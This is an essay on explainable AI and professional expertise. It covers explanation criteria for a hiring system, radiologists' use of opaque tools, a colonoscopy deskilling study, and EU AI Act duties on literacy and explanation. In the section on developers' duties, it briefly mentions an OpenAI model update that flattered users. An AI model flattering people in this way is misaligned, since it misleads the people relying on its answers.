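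Developers of language models still rely on professionals to define a good answer, even where those professionals are losing their lead in writing one. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 conversations about health, and had 262 physicians write the criteria for grading the answers. In the same project, physicians improved answers from OpenAI's 2024 models by editing them, but could not improve on answers from its April 2025 models.

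### What a rejected applicant needs to know

A bank's automated hiring system ranks a young Black woman last among the applicants. In *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, Baum, Köhl and Schmidt ask what would make it reasonable for her to trust that the decision was fair. The bank could give her a description of every neuron in the network and a record of every signal between them. This would be a true and complete account of what caused the ranking, but they consider it "beside the point" because it can't help her determine whether the ranking was fair.

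They think she needs to know what goal the system pursued and what information it used. For example, it might have been sorting applicants by qualification and had the information that she lacked the necessary work experience. They set three conditions for such an explanation:

- It is accurate if it is faithful to the goal and the information that led to the decision.
- It is graspable for a particular person if it uses only concepts that this person can grasp.
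- It is permissible if the decision, explained in this way, violates no moral requirement and no practical one. The practical requirements come from the system's purpose, so a hiring system that ranked people by shoe size would violate one.

An explanation can meet some of these conditions but not others. To illustrate graspability, Baum and colleagues imagine that the system has found a property of perfect employees that people have no concept for, and call it "blagh".

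| Explanation of the ranking | Accurate? | Graspable? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of every neuron | yes | no | she cannot tell |
| "The others have more blagh" | yes | no | she cannot tell |
| "You lack experience", when the cause was her race | no | yes | yes |
| "You are Black", when that was the cause | yes | yes | no |
| "You lack experience", when that was the cause | yes | yes | yes |

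A false explanation is the most dangerous kind because it makes an unfair decision look fair. An accurate explanation of a racist ranking would at least give the person ranked grounds to contest it.

Baum and colleagues also sketch a way to produce explanations that meet the conditions. One component would propose possible explanations that people can understand, based on the system's inputs and outputs. A second would extract the real causes from the network, and a third would match the two. The first component is not enough on its own, because several explanations may fit the same behaviour. For example, a program that turns the list 5, 3, 0 into 0, 3, 5 could be sorting the numbers or reversing them.

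The mechanism's third component must choose an explanation that is permissible only if the real one is. It could do this only if it could already tell whether the real causes were permissible, which is what the applicant wanted to find out. The paper acknowledges that the mechanism faces difficult obstacles, including how anyone could be certain that its components are trustworthy.

### A rule that everyone can read

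The applicant can understand an accurate rule and still lack a justification. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot work out, from nonintuitive ones, where people know the rules but cannot see why they make sense.

For example, Tobias Berg and colleagues found that customers of a German online shop who typed their names and addresses entirely in lower case were less likely to pay. A bank could turn this into a single line of code that deducts points from such applicants. The woman who was refused a loan would understand the rule at once, but she still wouldn't know why typing in lower case should count against her.

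An AI specialist could check whether the pattern also holds for the bank's customers. But a teacher might point out that some people write this way because of dyslexia, and a lawyer might ask whether the bank is allowed to treat them worse for it. Neither would need to know how the model found the pattern.

Selbst and Barocas think people often can't judge whether a model is justified without knowing why its developers made the choices they did, such as what to predict and which data to use. They therefore want developers to document these decisions. They also warn against relying too much on intuition, which can lead people to dismiss real patterns that seem strange and accept prejudices that seem familiar. A loan officer who finds a rule absurd has good reason to investigate it, but her reaction doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

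### Radiologists with opaque tools

In the study of 40 radiologists, researchers spent over 500 hours in three departments and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed.

Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer used their AI tool's results regularly. The tool drew circles around possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A nodule and a blood vessel can look alike in one image, but a vessel continues through the neighbouring images, while a nodule ends abruptly. The radiologists could therefore check each circle by scrolling through the images, and they also compared it with the patient's earlier scans. In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist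 had not. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He didn't need to know anything about the network to do this, because he was checking whether the patient's lung contained nodules.

The breast radiologists mostly glanced at their tool's marks and dismissed them. Many of the marks were on scars or calcium deposits that they knew from earlier images to be harmless, and they had little time to study the rest. The radiologists who assessed bone age wondered which bones their tool was using, but had no way to find out. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

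It is unclear which department's patients benefited, because the researchers did not have full records of what happened to them later. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that raised so many false alarms. But the tool once did not mark a spot that had worried one radiologist, and a colleague judged the spot harmless after further imaging. The patient might have avoided the extra tests if the radiologist had relied on the tool.

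Professionals can also make mistakes when they combine their own knowledge with an AI system's predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information did. The paper attributes the lack of improvement partly to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own evidence, although both may come from the same X-ray.

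In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem in which a system recommends the best decision given its information, but the person in charge knows something else that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation to be terrible. If the system doesn't reveal what it relied on, she can't combine the two. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant cleared his debts last week can correct a low score if she knows it was based on those debts. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the repayment changes anything.

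For medicine, *Critical Engagement* (2025) recommends designing AI models so that practitioners can understand how the models arrive at their recommendations and engage with those recommendations critically. The lung radiologists did so without such an explanation, but they had a scan to examine. A personnel manager who reads "unsuitable" beside an applicant's name has nothing comparable to examine, so explanations matter more in hiring.

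Another solution is to separate the roles of AI and doctors more clearly, so that their judgements aren't mixed. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the experiment with radiologists, and Eric Topol have proposed this. Topol says that several recent studies of generative AI, which includes language models, have not shown the synergy with physicians that many people expected. Separating the roles could save doctors from reconciling conflicting opinions, but somebody must still decide which cases the AI handles alone and check later whether that was wise.

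### Could professionals learn enough AI?

Professionals could narrow the gap themselves by learning about AI, and some already do. The managers in the hospital study, for example, included medically trained AI specialists. Learning to ask where a tool's labels came from also takes much less time than learning whether a radiologist would accept them. This is a good argument for AI literacy, but it also makes professional knowledge more valuable. AI training has limits too, since physicians with 20 hours of it still did worse when a language model gave them faulty advice.

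Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, warns that new professionals tend to know a lot about AI but have little experience of their own field, while older ones tend to have the experience but know little about computing. A hospital could therefore have many staff who understand either AI or patients, but few who understand both.

Another objection is that nobody needs both technical and professional knowledge if teams combine the two. Simkute supports this, based on a study of scientists and AI developers working together. She found that professionals often reject explanations of AI as too technical or irrelevant to their task, and she recommends that they keep working with developers after a system has been introduced. With such teams, not everyone has to become an AI specialist, but the teams still need professionals' knowledge. The approach also depends on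 those professionals keeping their skills.

### Does using AI erode professional skill?

A study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests they may not. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

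*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
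|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less attentive without it.

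However, this was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, an increase of 74 per cent. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, so the time they take can strongly affect how many they find.

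The examinations with AI also give reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent when they worked unaided before. If the doctors had only become less attentive without the tool, one would expect the rate with it to be at least as high as before. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if the patients or the working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost the same.

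*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent, because a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results reassuring. To settle the question, Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

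Professionals are still needed even if the effect is real. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice the AI's mistakes would then have more reason to protect their skill, because using the AI would weaken it. At the Polish centres, a computer switched the AI off on certain days, which gave them a simple way to monitor doctors' skill. Other hospitals could do the same and record how well their doctors perform without it.

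### What each side of a team can check

Suppose an AI specialist, a loan officer and a lawyer examine the bank's scoring system together.

| Question | Who can check it | What the others would see |
|---|---|---|
| Did some of the test loans also appear in the training data? | the AI specialist | an impressive test score |
| Does "repaid" include struggling borrowers whose loans the bank extended? | the loan officer | a column of ones and zeros |
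| Does the score change if only the postcode changes? | the AI specialist | one application at a time |
| May the bank refuse someone because of that difference? | the lawyer | the size of the difference |

Professionals in one field could learn to answer another field's questions, but they would have to learn much of that profession to do so. Some problems also require several professions at once. In the pneumonia case, someone had to find the pattern that made asthma look protective, and someone had to know that hospitals were giving asthma patients extra care.

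The conditions that Baum and colleagues set for explanations call for a similar division of work. The AI specialist is best placed to check whether an explanation of a refusal is accurate, while the lawyer and the loan officer are best placed to check whether it is permissible. The team would have to ask the applicant whether she can understand it. But all these checks depend on the specialist finding the real cause. If the specialist can't find it, the lawyer may approve a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

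## What knowledge and explanation does the law require, and for whom?

A lawyer can judge whether a bank's reason for refusing someone is legal only if somebody has to tell her what it is. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides this burden among several parties, none of whom has to become a computer scientist. The Act calls a company that develops an AI system a provider and an organisation that uses one a deployer, so the firm that sells the scoring system is a provider, the bank is a deployer, and the woman who was refused a loan is an affected person.

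### The duty to support AI literacy

The Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons, given their rights and obligations under the Act, to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm of AI. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes this definition in its guide *AI literacy*.

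The definition of AI literacy includes affected persons, but the duty in Article 4 does not extend to them. Providers and deployers have to support the literacy of their own staff and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The bank must therefore support the loan officer's AI literacy, taking into account her training, her experience and the people whose applications she scores, but it has no such duty to the applicant.

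The duty towards the officer has also weakened. The original Article 4, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller companies. Formal enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

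The Bundesnetzagentur says that organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer to comply. It recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It also suggests teaching in stages, from the basics of AI, through the systems an organisation actually uses, to the needs of particular roles. The later stages would probably help a loan officer most, since knowing that her system is unreliable for farmers is more useful to her than knowing the history of neural networks.

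A bank could comply with Article 4 by giving a course that leaves its staff no better at recognising wrong advice from AI. But a stricter rule that required results would be hard to write, because a regulator would need a test of whether training makes people better at judging when to rely on AI. Researchers have run few experiments that measure this.

### Overseers and developers

The bank's system also falls under stricter rules. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. For these systems, the Act goes beyond general literacy and deals separately with the people who oversee a system, the developers who have to inform them, and the people affected by its results.

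| Rule | Whose understanding it concerns | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | staff who operate or use the system | 2 February 2025, in its original form |
| Article 13, information from the developer | the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, competent human oversight | the people who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | the affected person | no new date in the Omnibus |

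For high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules on information and oversight start on 2 August 2028.

Requiring competence from overseers is much more realistic than requiring it from everyone. A bank with 500 loan officers might need only a few people to oversee its scoring system. They couldn't explain every score, but they could know enough about lending to recognise an absurd result, and enough about the system to tell when to expect one.

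They would depend on the developer for much of the second kind of knowledge. If a bank turns a general-purpose AI system into a loan-scoring system, it takes on the duties of a provider. The amended Article 25 then requires the original developer to give the bank technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

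The word "known" limits what the bank can learn. For example, when OpenAI released the update that flattered users, it could not have warned anyone how sycophantic the model would be, because it had not tested for sycophancy.

An exemption for older systems limits the effect of the start dates. If the bank starts using its scoring system in November 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union also extends the exemption to further copies of the same model, so a second bank could start using an identical system in 2029 on the same terms. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline. People may dispute what counts as a design change in a learned system, since retraining can change every weight without changing the code.

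The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk but does not mention Article 86, which suggests that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to that article. But if the applicant's right depends on the scoring system counting as high-risk, she may have to wait until December 2027 to use that right.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

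In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that giving the person affected a formula or an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. The judgment does not interpret the right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because that right did not yet apply, but the same question will arise whenever someone asks a bank for an explanation.

A small example shows why a formula is not enough. Suppose that a bank approves anyone who scores at least 50, and that it calculates the score as

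$$s = 60 + 0.5x_1 - 2x_2 - 8x_3.$$

The applicant receives this line in a letter. She cannot use it unless she also knows that $x_1$ is her monthly income in hundreds of euros, $x_2$ is her debts in thousands, and $x_3$ is 1 if she has moved house in the past year. To work out that she scored 49, she also needs the values the bank used for her, which were 30, 9 and 1. She then needs the pass mark to interpret that score.

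The bank could instead tell her that she missed the pass mark by one point, and that she would have passed if she had owed €1,000 less or had not moved house. This is shorter than the formula and much more useful. She might reply that she paid off €2,000 last month, or ask why moving house should count against her.

A specialist acting for her could still use the formula to check the bank's arithmetic. With a large neural network, though, even the specialist might not be able to turn the formula into a reason.

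### Are explanations owed to the public?

The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a reason why specialists' understanding is not enough. Governments and companies increasingly use AI to govern people, by which he means setting, applying and enforcing an institution's rules. He argues that good results alone do not make such power acceptable. Those who hold it must also use it properly, following known rules and answering for mistakes, and must have the right to hold it, which he thinks comes from democratic authorisation.

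Lazar then argues that power can meet these standards only if people can find out that it does. He imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables by computer, in secret, and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give this constable authority, because the constable can't show that the town appointed him. Similarly, an institution that governs people through AI must be able to explain its decisions well enough for a "reasonably competent" citizen to tell whether it is using its power properly. If only the developers can tell, the institution has not met this duty.

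Lazar thinks citizens need to be able to find out which rules and data a model used, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a slightly different model would have decided otherwise, and who was responsible. He does not think that they need to know how the model works inside, or that everyone is owed an explanation of every decision. His example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. Anyone who knows that it averaged people's incomes can see the flaw, because averaging makes someone who worked for only half the year look as if they had earned money all year.

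But Robodebt is an easy case, because someone could state the system's rule. Lazar also wants to know whether a system decided for the right reasons. With a learned system, finding that out may require the same account of its workings that he says citizens don't need.

London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good grounds to think their doctors are on their side. Neither may be true of a system that helps a judge decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. If the judge holds the defendant, nobody will ever know what he would have done if released. Lazar adds that ruling wisely and kindly does not make a dictator's power legitimate.

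A stronger reply is that citizens can delegate understanding, as they delegate the inspection of bridges. Lazar accepts something like this for cases where publishing an explanation would help people game a system or help an enemy in war. In those cases, he thinks it is enough to explain the system to the public's representatives. If citizens can delegate in this way, publicly appointed specialists could examine the bank's system on everyone's behalf, and the reasonably competent citizen would not have to understand their report in detail.

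I think this reply would be decisive if the duty were owed only to the public as a whole, but

Lazar holds that institutions also owe an explanation to the people whose freedom their decisions limit. An inspector's approval may satisfy the public that the bank's system is lawful in general, but the refused applicant can't learn from it whether the bank had her debts right. Relying on specialists also works only if they answer to the public, and those employed by the developer do not.

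### Can developers write explanations that people understand?

Lazar believes that developers already have the technical ability to provide most of the explanations he asks for. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether developers would write good explanations if a rule required them. The participants were 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had already worked, done research or held an internship in data science.

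The students received a model that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the system in general, as in a handbook, and a single diagnosis, as in a handout. The task was meant to take about eight hours.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students different versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were one sentence long, while others added a detailed list of requirements. Some gave a purpose, either helping people work with AI or preserving their dignity, and others gave none. These differences hardly affected what the students wrote. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and knew that their grades depended on following it.

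Grading made the students follow more of the policy, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand. The researchers judged that 87.7 per cent of the explanations for patients in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 85.7 per cent in the second. Many students highlighted parts of the photograph without saying what the highlighting meant. One printed a list of numbers for the top row of pixels. Only four explanations of a diagnosis met the policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Grading did improve the handbooks, more of which covered how nurses would use the device.

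The two groups took the course in different semesters, and the researchers told only the second group to write for nurses and patients, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of grading. But the poor result is more striking because the second group had extra help and still wrote mostly for people like themselves. A more serious limitation is that the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients. The students also had no doctors or nurses to consult, whereas a medical device company normally would.

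A few students wrote something a patient could use. One handout named the disease, said it could lead to severe loss of vision, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. The medical professionals Nahar and colleagues had interviewed wanted even less technical detail than the best handouts contained. The researchers recommend teaching developers to consider their readers and to use concrete methods, such as interviewing users. The experiments also suggest that technical competence can make explanations less useful, because the students explained what they found natural to explain.

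### Explaining what nobody understands

Neither better writing nor a stronger regulator would help a bank that has no faithful explanation to give. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems for the EU, to question a company's staff, order the company to explain its systems, and impose daily penalties if it does not comply. These powers can force a company to disclose what it knows, but they cannot make it explain what its system's developers do not understand themselves.

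A duty to explain could make matters worse if any clear and relevant-sounding reason would satisfy it. A bank that has to give a reason, but doesn't know why its system refused an applicant, may give a plausible one, such as her debts. She would probably believe it, and might spend a year paying them off before the system refuses her again for the real reason. To prevent this, the law would have to let the bank admit that it doesn't know, and attach some consequence to the admission, such as a fresh decision by a loan officer.

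The bank can still learn some facts about a network that nobody understands. Its staff could copy the application, reduce the debts by €1,000 and run the system again. If the network now approves the loan, they can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got it with €1,000 less debt.

Such tests can mislead in two ways. If a different postcode would also have led to approval, a bank that mentions only the debts is telling the truth but leaving out what a court would want to hear. And if the network refuses anyone who has either of two features, and the applicant has both, changing one at a time makes no difference, so the staff would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If an application contains 20 yes-or-no facts, they could test every pair with 190 runs, but there are more than a million possible combinations. A computer could run them all, but somebody would still have to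 decide which results to tell her.

A strict duty might achieve most by changing which systems banks buy. A bank that has to give faithful reasons could use a short formula instead of a network, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Suppose that out of 10,000 decisions the network gets 700 wrong and the formula gets 800 wrong, including 400 wrongful refusals. If the formula's reasons enabled more than 100 of the people wrongly refused to show that the bank was mistaken, and nobody could do the same against the network, the formula would leave fewer wrong decisions. This assumes that the bank doesn't also reverse correct refusals. The result would be different for a task such as reading X-rays, where no short formula comes close to a network's accuracy and patients could rarely correct a mistake themselves.
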